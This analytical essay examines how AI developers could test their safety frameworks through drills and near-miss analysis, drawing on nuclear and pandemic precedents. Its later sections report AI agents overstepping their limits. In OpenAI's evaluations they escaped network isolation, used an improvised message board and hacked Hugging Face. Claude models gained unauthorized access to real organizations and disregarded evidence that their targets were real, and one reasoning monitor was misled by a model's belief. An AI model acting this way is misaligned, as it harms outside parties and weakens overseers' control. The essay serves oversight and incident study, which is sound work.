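A test also covers only the routes that the testers use. The filters' performance in the bounties made no difference to the contractors' conversations that Anthropic left unfiltered for eleven months. To look for such gaps, the company could choose a harmless message that the filters should always block and send it through every product, internal tool and contractor account. This known-answer test for safeguards would be much easier to run than a bounty because it requires no ingenuity from the tester.

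None of these tests required a company to give anything up. Taylor and colleagues' evaluators reported to a referee, and no release depended on their answer. METR's review came closer. METR told Anthropic that the evidence for a safety conclusion was inadequate, but it accepted the conclusion itself, and Anthropic only had to correct its wording. To learn whether a developer would act when a trigger fires, someone has to give its decision-makers an unwelcome result and see what they do.

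## Drills and rehearsed triggers

In a drill, a company pretends that a model has crossed a threshold and gives mock evidence to the people who would have to act. Hospitals and power stations rehearse emergencies because real ones are too rare to learn from, and an AI developer whose trigger has never fired has the same problem. Until it does, a drill is the only way to practice the whole response.

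### Three kinds of drill

In a discussion exercise, often called a tabletop, people talk through an invented scenario. Suppose a new model seems to have reached CB-2, Anthropic's threshold for novel weapons. The chief executive, the Responsible Scaling Officer and the head of security each explain what they would do. They may discover that two of them each expected the other to tell the board. But they lose nothing by saying they would delay a release, so the exercise does little to show whether they would.

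In a functional drill, people carry out the response itself. Security staff move the model's weights to a restricted system, engineers extend the filters to more products, and someone stops a training run and restarts it. Everyone knows it is an exercise and has usually had time to prepare, so the drill may overstate how quickly the company would respond to a real trigger.

In an unannounced full test, a few organizers plant the evidence in ordinary work. They might present a model known to have a dangerous ability as the next release and let everyone else discover the ability. This can expose failures between the steps, such as a correct result that nobody reads for two weeks. But it is much harder to arrange, because the organizers have to step in before anyone alerts a regulator or investors. Executives who know that some alarms are fake may also hesitate over a real one. Many companies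 already accept these drawbacks on a small scale when they send their own staff fake phishing emails.

| Kind of drill | Conditions it exercises | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Discussion exercise | Declaring a crossing, in part; the response, on paper | Whether anyone would accept the cost, and whether the tools work |
| Functional drill | The response | Whether evaluators would notice a crossing and executives would declare it |
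| Unannounced full test | Detection, declaration and response, in order | Crossings unlike the planted one |

None of these exercises properly tests the remaining condition, that the threshold sits below the point of danger, because the organizers take the threshold as given. A discussion exercise can come close to testing it by starting with a model just under the threshold. If the participants would refuse to release that model without stronger safeguards, they think the threshold is too high.

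### What developers promised

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework (Beta)* (2023) made an early commitment to safety drills, listing them with outside audits and external access as ways to hold the company accountable. The Safety Advisory Group was to call for drills, with a recommended minimum of one a year. OpenAI wanted staff to build "muscle memory" for fast-moving emergencies and to practise withstanding "the pressures of our business or our culture", an ability that attacks on a filter cannot measure.

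The same document contains two example scenarios that would make good scripts for a discussion exercise. In one, staff discover a better way of prompting and forecast that the next model will reach the Critical level for cybersecurity within six months. They ask for an urgent review, the advisory group and the chief executive agree with them, and work on the model stops until the safeguards are good enough. Nobody objects in either scenario. A drill would be more useful if someone disputed the forecast and another company launched a rival product that week.

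In April 2025 OpenAI decided to "deprioritize safety drills" in favour of continuously attacking and assessing its safeguards, which it called a more durable approach, according to the list of changes in its *Preparedness Framework*. Continuous testing finds faults in the safeguards sooner than a yearly exercise, but it doesn't test the executives who must decide to use them. OpenAI also kept its fast-track procedure for urgent risks, and people forget rarely used procedures like this one without practice.

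OpenAI's newer *Frontier Governance Framework* describes an incident response plan with teams to investigate and contain AI safety incidents. OpenAI "may" review what it learned after an incident, but the framework doesn't commit it to rehearsing the plan. OpenAI (2026) published the document in May to explain how its practices fit new laws, and said the Preparedness Framework remained the foundation for managing the most serious risks.

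Anthropic made a more specific commitment in version 2.2 of its policy, from May 2025. It promised to write procedures for three situations and run exercises on them: pausing training because a model had reached a threshold, a security incident involving model weights, and a severe jailbreak or other weakness in a released model. The policy also named drastic steps that staff could have practised, such as withdrawing a model and replacing it with a weaker one. Version 3.4, now in force, lists eight governance measures, and readiness exercises are no longer among them. Anthropic does plan to improve its own attacks on its filters until they find more than bounty participants do, but this again tests a safeguard rather than a decision.

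Neither OpenAI nor Anthropic appears to have published the results of a drill, so outsiders don't know whether OpenAI held even one yearly drill before making them a lower priority, or whether Anthropic ever practised a pause. Both companies may have done so and learned a lot, but outsiders can't gain confidence from drills they don't hear about.

### Rehearsing the aftermath

In *AI companies plot "day after" scenarios for public revolt*, Curi (2026) reported for Axios in October that executives at Anthropic, OpenAI and other developers have been privately working through what would happen after an AI catastrophe. They think the most likely event is a cyberattack that cuts off banking, the internet, or even power and water. An OpenAI spokesperson said its teams "discuss and work through" a range of scenarios, so these are discussion exercises. The spokesperson added that the company does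 not treat the scenarios as inevitable. Anthropic declined to comment.

According to Curi, the planning is mainly about educating members of Congress before a disaster so that the companies can influence the laws that follow. It covers how the public and politicians would treat a company after its safety framework had failed or proved irrelevant, so it does not rehearse the framework itself. An executive could do very well in this exercise without knowing who has the authority to stop a training run.

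Governments have rehearsed AI incidents too. In June 2024 the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency held a four-hour tabletop exercise on responding to an AI security incident, with more than 50 experts from government and industry. It held another that September and used both to write a guide, published in January 2025, on how companies and agencies should share information. The research organization RAND has run a series of "Day After" exercises about artificial general intelligence, meaning AI with broadly human-level ability. *Infinite Potential*, by Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, describes one about a robot insurgency. These exercises can show whether officials know whom to call, but they start too late to test whether a developer would have noticed and declared that its AI had crossed a threshold.

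Some members of Congress want to require a kill switch for advanced AI, but Curi notes that experts doubt anyone could turn off every system. A functional drill could largely settle whether a single company can turn off its own models.

### A rehearsed trigger

The closest thing to a published drill is a report that Anthropic wrote in 2025. Its policy at the time required a detailed case about the dangers of misaligned models once a model reached AI R&D-4, the lower research threshold, which Anthropic later dropped. No model had reached that threshold, but Anthropic wrote the case for Claude Opus 4 as practice and had METR and an internal team review it.

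The report covered sabotage, meaning harmful actions a model takes on its own initiative that contribute to a later catastrophe. Anthropic examined nine ways this could happen, such as a model poisoning the training data of its successors. It concluded that the risk was very low but not negligible, based on three general claims: Opus 4 was unreliable at long, complex tasks, it could not reliably hide its reasoning while doing them, and it was unlikely to have dangerous goals that persisted across conversations.

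The most valuable discovery, which came from a routine question, was that Anthropic may have underestimated how much its training penalized what a model wrote in its chain of thought, the reasoning it writes out before it answers. A model penalized for writing down bad intentions may learn to leave them out, and innocent-looking reasoning is then weak evidence of good intentions. METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025) describes a checklist of assumptions that METR asked Anthropic to confirm, including several about the chain of thought. Anthropic first answered that the amount of such training pressure had been negligible. When METR asked for details, Anthropic investigated, found evidence that it might not have been, and revised parts of its risk report.

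So Anthropic had been mistaken, or at least too confident, about how it had trained its own model, and its argument partly depended on those training details. An outsider exposed this hidden fault in the evidence by asking a follow-up question when no decision was pending. If the threshold had really fired, the company might have relied on its first answer.

METR agreed that the risk was very low but had three significant objections to the final version. Opus 4 might be able to conceal simple bad motives without written reasoning. It might also recognize that it was being tested without showing it, which would weaken Anthropic's tests of its behaviour. And Anthropic had not explained how hard it would be for a model to sabotage safety research or poison training data inside the company. METR was not very worried, partly because Opus 4 had limited abilities, but this reason becomes weaker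 as models become more capable. An earlier draft of the review listed 6 significant issues and 17 minor ones, compared with 3 and 9 in the final version. Some of the remaining issues were new, so the two organizations resolved more issues than the difference between these totals.

The exercise also showed how long this kind of response takes. METR received a draft on 20 August and assessed the last version on 26 October, 67 days later. By then it had interviewed only one employee to check the company's answers. Anthropic had put completeness ahead of speed, which is sensible for a first attempt, but Opus 4 had been on sale since May. A company that needed such a report before a release would have had to wait months or accept a much hastier one. Anthropic now asks outside reviewers to comment within 30 days.

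Afterwards, Anthropic altered its training to make models' written reasoning more faithful and easier to check. When it launched Opus 4.5, it promised a sabotage report for every later model that was clearly more capable, which is why it published one for Opus 4.6. METR's review also became a template. In its current policy, Anthropic asks outside reviewers to cover the same four subjects: the adequacy of the information, the rigour of the analysis, any disagreements, and recommendations for reducing risk. METR had to submit its review to Anthropic before publication, although Anthropic changed nothing. Under the current policy, reviewers must protect confidential information but can otherwise publish what they like.

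Anthropic was slower to act on another warning. METR recommended developing tests that could establish an upper bound on the abilities of models that can do tasks lasting tens or hundreds of hours. Less than four months later, Anthropic's automated-research tests had largely saturated, and it relied on its staff survey instead.

The pilot rehearsed only part of the response. Nobody had to declare that a threshold had been crossed, and no release depended on METR's opinion. A harder rehearsal would use a model still awaiting release, and the developer would promise in advance to hold it back if the reviewer found a critical flaw.

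### How often to test what sits idle

Engineers have a simple method for deciding how often to test rarely used equipment. A shutdown valve in a chemical plant may stay open for years, and if it sticks open, nobody will know until it has to close. Operators therefore run proof tests, closing the valve at regular intervals to check that it still works.

Suppose faults appear at a rate of λ per year and operators test every T years, repairing whatever they find. A fault is equally likely to appear at any point between two tests, so on average it stays hidden for half the interval, or T/2. The safeguard is therefore out of action for a share of the time equal to about

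λ × T/2.

With one hidden fault every five years, λ is 0.2 per year. The formula overstates the problem when tests are far apart, because it counts new faults in a safeguard that has already failed. The last column corrects for this with 1 − (1 − e^(−λT))/(λT).

| Time between tests | Share of time out of action, simple formula | Share of time out of action, exact |
|---|---|---|
| 1 month | 0.8% | 0.8% |
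| 3 months | 2.5% | 2.5% |
| 1 year | 10% | 9.4% |
| 5 years | 50% | 37% |

If nobody ever tests the safeguard, there is a 63% chance that it has failed by the end of the fifth year.

One fault in five years is a reasonable rate for a valve but probably too low for a procedure at an AI company, where staff leave, new products appear, and the rules change. Anthropic issued five versions of its policy between February and July 2026, and each could have made somebody's instructions out of date. If a response plan develops two hidden faults a year, yearly drills would leave it broken 57% of the time, compared with 8% for monthly drills. By this arithmetic, OpenAI should have held its drills more often than once a year.

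Monthly drills of an entire response would be a heavy burden, so a company will be tempted to test the easy parts often and the rest seldom. Frequent partial tests help less than they seem to. In the earlier example of one fault in five years, suppose a monthly test can find four out of five kinds of fault. The remaining kind stays hidden until a full test every five years. The safeguard would still be out of action about 10% of the time, roughly the same as with one complete test a year, and nearly all of that comes from the faults the monthly test cannot find. A company that constantly attacks its own filters but never rehearses the decision to withdraw a model is in this position.

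Tests also have drawbacks. If each one takes the safeguard out of service for a day, the best interval is about two months, because testing more often would cause more downtime than it prevented. Halting a large training run for a drill is expensive, but a company could practise on a small run first. Stock exchanges similarly rehearse trading halts without stopping the real market.

The proof-testing formula also assumes that somebody repairs each fault as soon as a test finds it. A mechanic can usually repair a faulty valve, but fixing a weakness that a drill exposes in a large organization may require money, new laws and the cooperation of people who did not take part in the drill.

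### Two exercises before COVID-19

Britain and the United States both rehearsed a severe flu pandemic shortly before COVID-19, so we can compare what the exercises found with what later went wrong.

Exercise Cygnus involved more than 950 people from national and local bodies over three days in October 2016. The scenario began in the seventh week of an imaginary pandemic that could infect up to half the British population and cause between 200,000 and 400,000 extra deaths. Ministers held mock emergency meetings. The official report concluded that the country's plans and capacity could not cope with a severe pandemic, and it listed 22 detailed lessons.

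One lesson concerned hospitals' plans to free beds by moving patients into social care. Local officials doubted that social care could take them. In one month in the spring of 2020, before hospitals routinely tested these patients for the virus, English hospitals discharged about 25,000 people into care homes. Care homes later had many deaths.

The exercise also showed that a plan may fail because the person in charge won't carry it out. Jeremy Hunt, then the health secretary, later told the public inquiry into the pandemic that officials in the exercise had asked him to approve clearing patients out of intensive care and that he had refused, which no one could have learned from reading the plan. An AI company might learn from a drill that its chief executive would refuse to withdraw a popular model.

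The government did act on some findings. Officials drafted emergency legislation that they reused for the Coronavirus Act of March 2020, and the government set up an ethics advisory committee. But preparations for leaving the European Union without a deal took staff away from the work, and the board responsible for it did not meet for a year from November 2018. By June 2020 the government had completed only 8 of the 22 lessons. It had also kept the report unpublished, so care providers had little chance to prepare for a weakness they had not been told about. It released the report in October 2020, only after the *Guardian* had obtained a leaked copy.

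The American exercise, Crimson Contagion, ran through much of 2019 and ended with a four-day functional drill in August. Federal agencies, 12 states and dozens of hospitals responded to an imaginary flu virus that arrived from China and killed 586,000 Americans. According to a draft report from October, agencies were unsure who was in charge, states struggled to get supplies, and the country could not make enough protective equipment for itself. All three problems returned within six months. States bid against each other for masks and ventilators, and in March 2020 the federal government moved leadership of the COVID-19 response from the health department to its emergency management agency.

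Officials later cited a September 2019 executive order on flu vaccines as one result of Crimson Contagion. The order did nothing for the supply of masks, but the United States had only about five months between the August drill and its first COVID-19 case. Crimson Contagion is therefore mainly evidence about whether drills find weaknesses. Britain had more than three years after Cygnus, so that exercise is a better test of whether anyone fixes the weaknesses found.

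The vaguer findings from these exercises are weak evidence of foresight, because reports on drills often list confused leadership and scarce supplies, and some of those problems will turn up in any later disaster. The warning about moving hospital patients into social care is stronger evidence, because it named a particular plan and the reason it would fail. The drills were also a better guide than the preparedness scores. The Global Health Security Index ranked the United States first in the same month that the draft report on Crimson Contagion described how the country's simulated response had broken down.

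Both exercises left gaps, however, because their planners had chosen flu. Cygnus began when the imaginary virus had already spread widely, so nobody practised mass testing or considered a national lockdown. Alice, a smaller British exercise earlier in 2016, imagined an outbreak of the MERS coronavirus and raised questions about quarantine and contact tracing, but the government put far more effort into preparing for flu. A developer that rehearses only for a biological weapon could be just as unprepared when a model is unexpectedly good at hacking.

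AI companies could apply a lesson from Cygnus with little effort. After each drill, a company could publish the faults it found, who is responsible for fixing each one and by when, withholding only details that would help an attacker. It could then run the same scenario again once the fixes were due. If the same fault reappeared, outsiders would have good evidence that the company does not fix the faults it finds in drills.

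## Near misses and safeguards that failed without harm

Safeguards sometimes fail outside tests, and most of these failures hurt nobody. Like a drill, such a near miss shows which protections worked and which did not, but someone has to notice it and ask how close it came to disaster.

### Eighteen months before Three Mile Island

On 24 September 1977 the Davis-Besse nuclear plant in Ohio lost its feedwater, which carries heat away from the reactor. Pressure rose, and a relief valve opened as designed but stuck open, so cooling water drained out. Emergency pumps started automatically. The operators saw a high water level in one part of the system, took it to mean the reactor had plenty of water, and cut the pumps back. After about 20 minutes someone realized that the relief valve was still open and shut a second valve behind it. The reactor had been running at only 9% of full power, and its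 fuel survived.

Bert Dunn, an engineer at Babcock & Wilcox, which had designed the reactor, warned in February 1978 that the same mistake at full power could well have damaged the fuel. He wanted the company to tell the operators of its other reactors not to cut the pumps back too soon. The company had still not done so on 28 March 1979, when another of its reactors, at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania, lost its feedwater at 97% power. As before, the relief valve stuck open and the operators cut back the pumps. More than two hours passed before anyone closed off the valve, and about half the core melted.

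### The precursor method

The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) started its accident precursor programme a few months later. A review committee had recommended such analyses in 1978. For each event, analysts calculate the chance that the reactor's core would have been damaged, given what had already gone wrong.

In *Nuclear Accident Precursor Assessment*, Sattison (2004) explains that analysts assess near misses with an event tree. The tree starts with a problem such as a loss of feedwater and splits at each protection into a success branch and a failure branch. Analysts follow the failure branch wherever a protection failed in the actual event. For the remaining protections, they estimate failure rates from plants' operating records and allow for the chance that operators would have fixed the problem in time.

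Suppose a nuclear plant loses its feedwater and its first backup pump is broken. A second pump fails 1 time in 100, and when it does, operators fail to restore cooling soon enough 1 time in 20. The chance of core damage is 0.01 × 0.05, or 1 in 2,000. According to the NRC's *Accident Sequence Precursor Program Summary Description* (2024), an event generally counts as a precursor if this chance is above 1 in a million, and as a significant precursor if it is at least 1 in 1,000. But if poor maintenance broke the first pump, it may have damaged the second one too. If the second pump would then fail 1 time in 10, the chance of core damage rises to 1 in 200, and the event counts as a significant precursor.

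Analysts also assess faults that someone finds before anything else goes wrong. They calculate how much each fault raised the probability of core damage over the whole time it was present, so a broken pump that nobody notices for eleven months counts eleven times as much as one that staff repair after one month.

An analyst also has to decide which favorable conditions to treat as luck. Davis-Besse looks fairly mild if the analyst takes the reactor's low power as given. If the same sequence could just as easily have started at full power, as Dunn feared, the plant came very close to core damage.

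The programme's first study was Minarick and Kukielka's *Precursors to Potential Severe Core Damage Accidents* (1982), which covered 1969 to 1979. According to the Union of Concerned Scientists' *Nuclear Plant Risk Studies*, the researchers screened 19,400 reports from plants, examined 529 events in detail, and identified 169 precursors, 52 of which they judged significant. They estimated 2.3 severe core damage accidents per 1,000 reactor-years, or about one every four years in a fleet of 100 reactors. Three events, including the Three Mile Island accident, contributed most of the risk. For 1980 and 1981, after the regulator had ordered many changes, the estimate fell to 1.6 accidents per 10,000 reactor-years, or about one every 60 years in a fleet of the same size.

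The method's main advantage is providing data when there are no accidents. Sattison's tables for 1984 to 1997 list more than 300 events above the one-in-a-million threshold, eight of which would count as significant today. No American reactor suffered core damage in those years, so a count of accidents alone would have been zero for all fourteen. Sattison warns against reading an overall trend into the figures, because the NRC kept changing its models and its rules for selecting events. Analysts also left out some potentially significant events because they had too little information or found them impractical to analyse. In 1990 they set aside 53 such events and analysed 28 precursors.

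All this depends on complete reporting. The law requires American plants to report any failure or degradation of a safety function, and the NRC has resident inspectors at every plant who would probably notice an omission. Sattison calls compliance "virtually absolute". But reporting was not enough to prevent Three Mile Island. Babcock & Wilcox and the NRC both knew about the Davis-Besse event before the accident. The first precursor study might have helped to prevent it, but appeared three years afterward.

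### Why people find near misses reassuring

Robin Dillon and Catherine Tinsley tested how people judge near misses in *How Near-Misses Influence Decision Making Under Risk* (2008). They asked students, NASA employees and contractors to rate the manager of a space mission that succeeded, failed, or escaped failure only by luck. People rated the lucky manager about as highly as the successful one, and both well above the manager whose mission failed.

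In further experiments, participants had to decide whether to drive a rover on Mars in dangerous weather. Those who knew about earlier near misses chose the riskier option more often than those who didn't. The same odds of failure felt less dangerous to them, even if they had not lowered their estimate of those odds. So giving executives a more accurate probability may not be enough to change what they do.

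Some reassurance can be justified. A backup working when the first protection fails is evidence for the backup, but the protections deserve no credit if the outcome depended on the reactor happening to be at low power. The precursor method makes analysts separate these cases. The wording of a report may also help. In later work on hurricanes and other hazards, Tinsley, Dillon and Matthew Cronin found that people became more willing to protect themselves when they saw a near miss as a disaster that almost happened, rather than one that didn't.

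Aviation has concentrated on getting people to report near misses. In December 1974, a TWA airliner approaching Washington's Dulles airport descended too early and hit a mountain, killing all 92 people on board. Six weeks earlier, a United Airlines crew had made the same mistake on the same approach and narrowly escaped. United warned its own pilots, but the warning did not reach TWA's.

Since 1976, pilots, air traffic controllers and others have been able to report mistakes and hazards confidentially to NASA. NASA removes identifying details and alerts the people who can fix the problem. The Federal Aviation Administration, which pays for the system, generally waives the penalty for an unintentional violation if the person reports it within ten days. This protection does not cover accidents or crimes. It also matters that NASA cannot punish anyone. Nobody knows how many near misses go unreported,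 so the reports show what kinds of danger exist but not how common they are.

### Eleven months without filters

Anthropic's most serious known near miss concerns its filters against biological weapons. The company introduced them in May 2025, when it first applied its ASL-3 protections, but until April 2026 they did not run on any conversations on the platforms where contractors test and rate its models. According to The Next Web's account of Anthropic's August risk report, about 50,000 people had access to these platforms and generated around 133 million exchanges. The vast majority of them could hold open-ended conversations with the models.

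A flag meant for Anthropic's internal use caused the failure. It turned off both the blocking and the logging that would have sent suspicious conversations for review, so the means of noticing that the safeguard was off was disabled too. A precursor analyst who treated blocking and logging as separate protections would have badly underestimated the risk, like an engineer who assumes that two badly maintained pumps will fail independently.

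The next protection was the vetting of contractors, which outside vendors carried out. Anthropic admits that many of these vendors could not have screened out even the less sophisticated people its CB-1 threshold covers. According to a footnote, someone planning an attack could probably have got a job with a vendor, for example as a red-teamer, who is paid to try to make the model misbehave.

Anthropic still had the raw transcripts, so it later used Claude Sonnet 5 to check everything people had typed during the period for harmful biological content. Sonnet 5 flagged 1,197 transcripts as high risk.

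| Source of the flagged transcripts | Number | How many staff read |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's own teams, using the same platforms | 757 | Not reported |
| Deliberate red-teaming exercises | 378 | 30, chosen at random |
| Everyone else | 62 | All |

Staff found no clearly concerning misuse, although a handful of conversations could have served either legitimate or harmful research. Anthropic considers it very unlikely that the gap increased real-world risk, partly because most conversations were short.

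The review is good evidence against widespread misuse, but weaker evidence against one careful attacker. Anthropic thought an attacker could use red-teaming as cover, yet staff read only 30 of the 378 red-teaming transcripts. Even if all 30 were innocent, as many as 34 of the 378 could have been concerning, at 95% confidence. An attacker whose conversations Sonnet 5 did not flag would not appear in the table. Anthropic could estimate how likely that was by planting a few hundred harmful conversations among the real ones and counting how many Sonnet 5 flags.

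The conversations were short, but that is only partly reassuring. Mowshowitz points out that someone trying to build a weapon may be stuck on one problem that a single answer could solve.

Although no harm resulted, Anthropic concluded that the discovery meant "an increased likelihood of other, similar issues unknown to us", and it raised its estimate of the risk its models had posed in February from "very low" to "low". Its February report had not considered the contractor platforms. Mowshowitz agrees that the likelihood of similar mistakes is the right thing to worry about. If someone told him they had beaten the filters, he would think there was a good chance they had gone around them rather than through them.

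A second failure on the same platforms makes this more plausible. After an outsider's tip in April 2026, Anthropic confirmed that a few contractors had exploited a flaw to access models they were not authorized to use. These included Mythos Preview, which ran on the platforms without biological filters for about two weeks. The access had been open for several weeks before Anthropic learned of it, and Anthropic then contained the problem within 90 minutes.

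### A precursor estimate for the filters

The NRC estimates how close reactor incidents came to a catastrophe, using decades of data on how often parts such as pumps fail. Anthropic would have difficulty making a similar estimate for the filter gap because nobody knows how many contractors would want to build a biological weapon.

The rates in this calculation are invented for illustration. Suppose 10% of contractors with this aim notice that the filters are off and ask the model for serious help. Of those who ask, 10% get decisive help that they couldn't have found elsewhere, and 1% of those go on to build and release a weapon. Suppose also that Anthropic's later review would catch 90% of the people who asked. The table compares two rates of malicious intent among the 50,000 contractors.

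| | 1 in 10,000 is malicious | 1 in 10 million is malicious |
|---|---|---|
| Expected number of malicious contractors | 5 | 0.005 |
| Expected number who ask for help | 0.5 | 0.0005 |
| Chance of catastrophe, before the review | 1 in 2,000 | 1 in 2 million |
| Chance that the review finds nobody | 64% | Over 99.9% |
| Chance of catastrophe, after a review that finds nobody | 1 in 20,000 | 1 in 20 million |

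By the NRC's standards, the event in the first column would be a serious precursor, and the one in the second would be too unlikely to count. The review is only weak evidence about which rate is right. Someone who thought the two rates equally likely beforehand would still give the higher one a 39% chance after a review that found nobody. Even if one of the rates is right for the general public, it could be too low for contractors, because an attacker might seek out the job.

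Real estimates also vary widely. Mowshowitz cites figures from Anthropic's August report that range from 1 in 20,000 to 1 in 50 per decade for the chance of a catastrophe from novel weapons.

Anthropic can learn which improvements matter most without knowing how many contractors are malicious. If it had found the gap after one month, and contractors had used the platforms at a steady pace, the estimate in either column would have been about eleven times lower. The gap would also have been much less dangerous if the blocking had been off but the logs had stayed on. Anthropic can also measure how long its safeguards stay broken, and that is the time it most needs to reduce.

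### Warnings before the Hugging Face breach

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing on hacking tasks broke into the systems of Hugging Face, the model-sharing company. The agents ran their own code on 41 of Hugging Face's servers and downloaded private code, so this was more than a near miss, but several near misses came before it. The table lists the events in order, based on OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) and Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026).

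| Date | What people at OpenAI noticed | What they did |
|---|---|---|
| Late May | An internal team saw an agent using an improvised message board, and agents reaching the internet when they weren't allowed to | The significance did not reach the leaders who later handled the July incident |
| 27 June | A monitoring tool raised an alert, which staff traced to agents using the board to move through the network | On-call staff let the evaluation continue |
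| 4–5 July | Heavy activity by agents caused an internal software service to fail | The security team opened an incident and rebuilt the service, and the evaluations resumed |
| 19 July | A monitoring tool flagged unusual activity involving internal credentials | OpenAI began stopping the evaluation and investigating |

The main break-in began on 11 July. Hugging Face disclosed it publicly on 16 July, and OpenAI linked the break-in to its own agents on 20 July. According to Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026), OpenAI had not known that its agents were hacking Hugging Face.

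Staff could have asked the precursor question on 27 June. OpenAI had meant to keep these agents away from the internet and from each other, but both protections had already failed. The main remaining protections for outsiders were the agents' own restraint, the security of any systems they reached, and the chance that someone at OpenAI would stop them. Nobody could have calculated the risk precisely, but these were poor protections to rely on during a test of hacking ability.

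This is easier to see now than it was then. OpenAI's security staff may have handled many alerts that came to nothing, which would have made any single alert look less important. OpenAI accepts that "some early signals" could have prompted an earlier response.

The July repairs were inadequate for a different reason. The security team restored the service and closed a known weakness, which incidentally erased the message board. But the leaders handling the incident did not know about the board or why it mattered, so they had no reason to check whether it had returned. The agents rebuilt it by 8 July. OpenAI had treated the event as a security incident and removed exposed credentials, but it did not yet understand what the board and the agents' internet access meant for its ability to contain the agents.

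At OpenAI's request, METR and Redwood Research, another independent research group, investigated the agents' behaviour. OpenAI asked them to examine only 7 to 13 July, which covers many of the key events but none of the warnings in May and June. Outsiders therefore rely mainly on OpenAI's own account of the decisions that could have prevented the break-in.

### Three incidents in 141,006 runs

OpenAI disclosed its role on 21 July, and two days later Anthropic began to check its own tests. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes a review of 141,006 evaluation runs in which Claude could have reached the internet. The company stopped all its cybersecurity evaluations on the first day and had identified three incidents by the second. In each, a Claude model had gained unauthorized access to a real organization's systems.

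The most serious incident involved four runs, in which Claude obtained credentials and reached a database with several hundred rows of a real company's data. In another incident, Claude published malicious software that ran on 15 outside systems. In the last, it broke into a company's application. Neither Anthropic nor Irregular, the partner that built the tests, noticed any of this at the time. The two affected organizations that Anthropic could contact hadn't noticed either.

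Rare events like these are easy to miss. According to *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), Anthropic had mostly run automated reviews on a sample of transcripts after the tests were over. The three incidents involved only six runs, so a random 5% sample of transcripts would have about a 26% chance of including any of the six.

The first search was incomplete too. In August, while collecting transcripts for METR, Anthropic found a set it had overlooked, which contained a fourth incident, from January 2026. It then scanned about 481 million transcripts for signs of internet access, and Claude reviewed the 9.2 million that had them. This search found the same four incidents and nothing else as serious.

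The search found all four known incidents, which was a useful check. But by the same arithmetic as the rule of three, a search that catches only about half of such incidents could still have found all four. The company also knew what the four looked like when it designed the search.

In a letter to Anthropic, Congressman Greg Casar (2026) complained that nothing suggested the company's own systems would ever have caught the incidents. He wrote that the earliest had gone undetected for about three months, and the discovery of the January incident raises that to more than six. He also asked how often in the past year Anthropic's internal models had acted outside their authorized containers, and said the company had not answered. Outsiders would need this figure for a precursor programme, which has to count small failures as well as serious ones.

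All four incidents involved tests built by the same partner. The Next Web's *Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts to find four models* therefore treats them as a supply-chain problem rather than four independent model failures. This persuasively explains why nobody noticed, but it explains less fully why the models attacked, since Anthropic also found fault with their behaviour.

### Replaying a near miss

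AI developers can restart a model from the middle of a saved transcript many times and count how often it causes harm. This gives them an advantage over nuclear engineers, who cannot rerun the Davis-Besse event to see how often it would have ended in a meltdown.

Anthropic changed its view of one incident after rerunning parts of it. In July, it had noted that its newest model, an internal research model, stopped attacking once it identified its target as real, and had counted this among its reasons for "cautious optimism". When Anthropic later restarted the model from points in that transcript, the model kept attacking in most of the reruns. Anthropic now says the original outcome may have been lucky. Like the people in Dillon and Tinsley's experiments, it had at first given credit for a result that depended heavily on chance.

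In July the company considered the incidents closer to operational failures than to problems with the models, because the prompts had told Claude that it had no internet access. It later concluded that the models had tended to disregard evidence that they were on the real internet, and had been reckless in pursuing their tasks. Claude Mythos 5, which published the malicious software, behaved much the same when given clearer evidence that the systems were real, and stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous.

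Anthropic then tested whether other protections would have stopped the three main incidents, in effect filling in the remaining branches of an event tree by experiment. The cybersecurity filters for Claude Fable 5 would have blocked all three, and its filters for dangerous actions by coding agents would have blocked two. One new kind of monitor, which reads a model's reasoning after the event, would have missed the Mythos 5 incident because the reasoning led it to classify the environment as simulated.

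This is better evidence than a statement that other safeguards would have worked, although it applies only to these incidents. Anthropic's new live monitors also catch the behaviour reliably, but this was an easier test because the company built them after learning about the incidents. The monitor's failure may be the most useful result, because if a model's mistaken beliefs can mislead the monitor, the model and the monitor can fail together.

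Replaying an incident in simulation may not show how a model would act in a real one. Anthropic also built a simulated version of the Mythos 5 scenario, in which that model took a severely harmful action about 80% of the time, compared with about 30% for Claude Opus 5 and Claude Mythos 5.1. The newer models acted harmfully only after correctly saying that the environment was simulated, so Anthropic is unsure what they would do on the real internet.

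### What the law requires

None of the three sets of AI incident-reporting rules that matter most for the leading developers includes a general duty to report near misses.

California's SB 53 requires developers to report a "critical safety incident" to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovering it. Three of the four kinds of incident involve actual harm, such as a loss of control that causes death or injury. The fourth applies even without injury, when a model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring in a way that shows a materially greater risk of catastrophe, unless this happens in a test designed to provoke it.

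New York's RAISE Act was broader when legislators passed it in June 2025. It covered a critical failure of a company's technical or administrative controls if the failure provided demonstrable evidence of an increased risk of critical harm. Governor Kathy Hochul and the legislature then agreed on amendments that brought the law much closer to California's, though with a shorter deadline of 72 hours. It takes effect in January 2027.

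The EU's Code of Practice asks developers to report serious incidents, with deadlines from two to fifteen days after they learn of their model's involvement. Most kinds of incident count only if they cause serious harm to people, property, infrastructure or fundamental rights. A serious cybersecurity breach, such as the theft of a model's weights, counts even if nobody gets hurt. A report on a serious incident may also have to include data on near misses that appear to be connected with it.

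| Event in 2026 | SB 53 | RAISE Act | EU Code |
|---|---|---|---|
| Biological filters off for eleven months, no known misuse | Not required | Not required; the 2025 version might have required it | Not required |
| Agents break into another company's systems during a test | Only if the agents' conduct counts as deceiving the developer | As in California | Possibly, as a cybersecurity breach |

An internal research model carried out most of the Hugging Face breach, and The Next Web's *OpenAI says earlier signals could have prevented the Hugging Face breach* notes that Europe's reporting rules may not cover the incident.

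The deadlines also start only when a company discovers an incident or learns of its model's involvement. A developer therefore has nothing to report if it never looks through old transcripts, and it has a reason not to look, because a careful search creates work and embarrassment. Anthropic disclosed its filter gap partly to encourage other developers to check for the same problem, but no rival had published anything comparable about its own safeguards by the time The Next Web covered the August report.

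Disclosure can also bring legal trouble. In August the Alabama attorney general's office subpoenaed OpenAI over the Hugging Face incident. That seems reasonable when another company has been hacked, and the protection pilots get for reporting incidents would not cover an accident either. For events without a victim, lawmakers could offer something closer to that protection, with lighter penalties for companies that report promptly.

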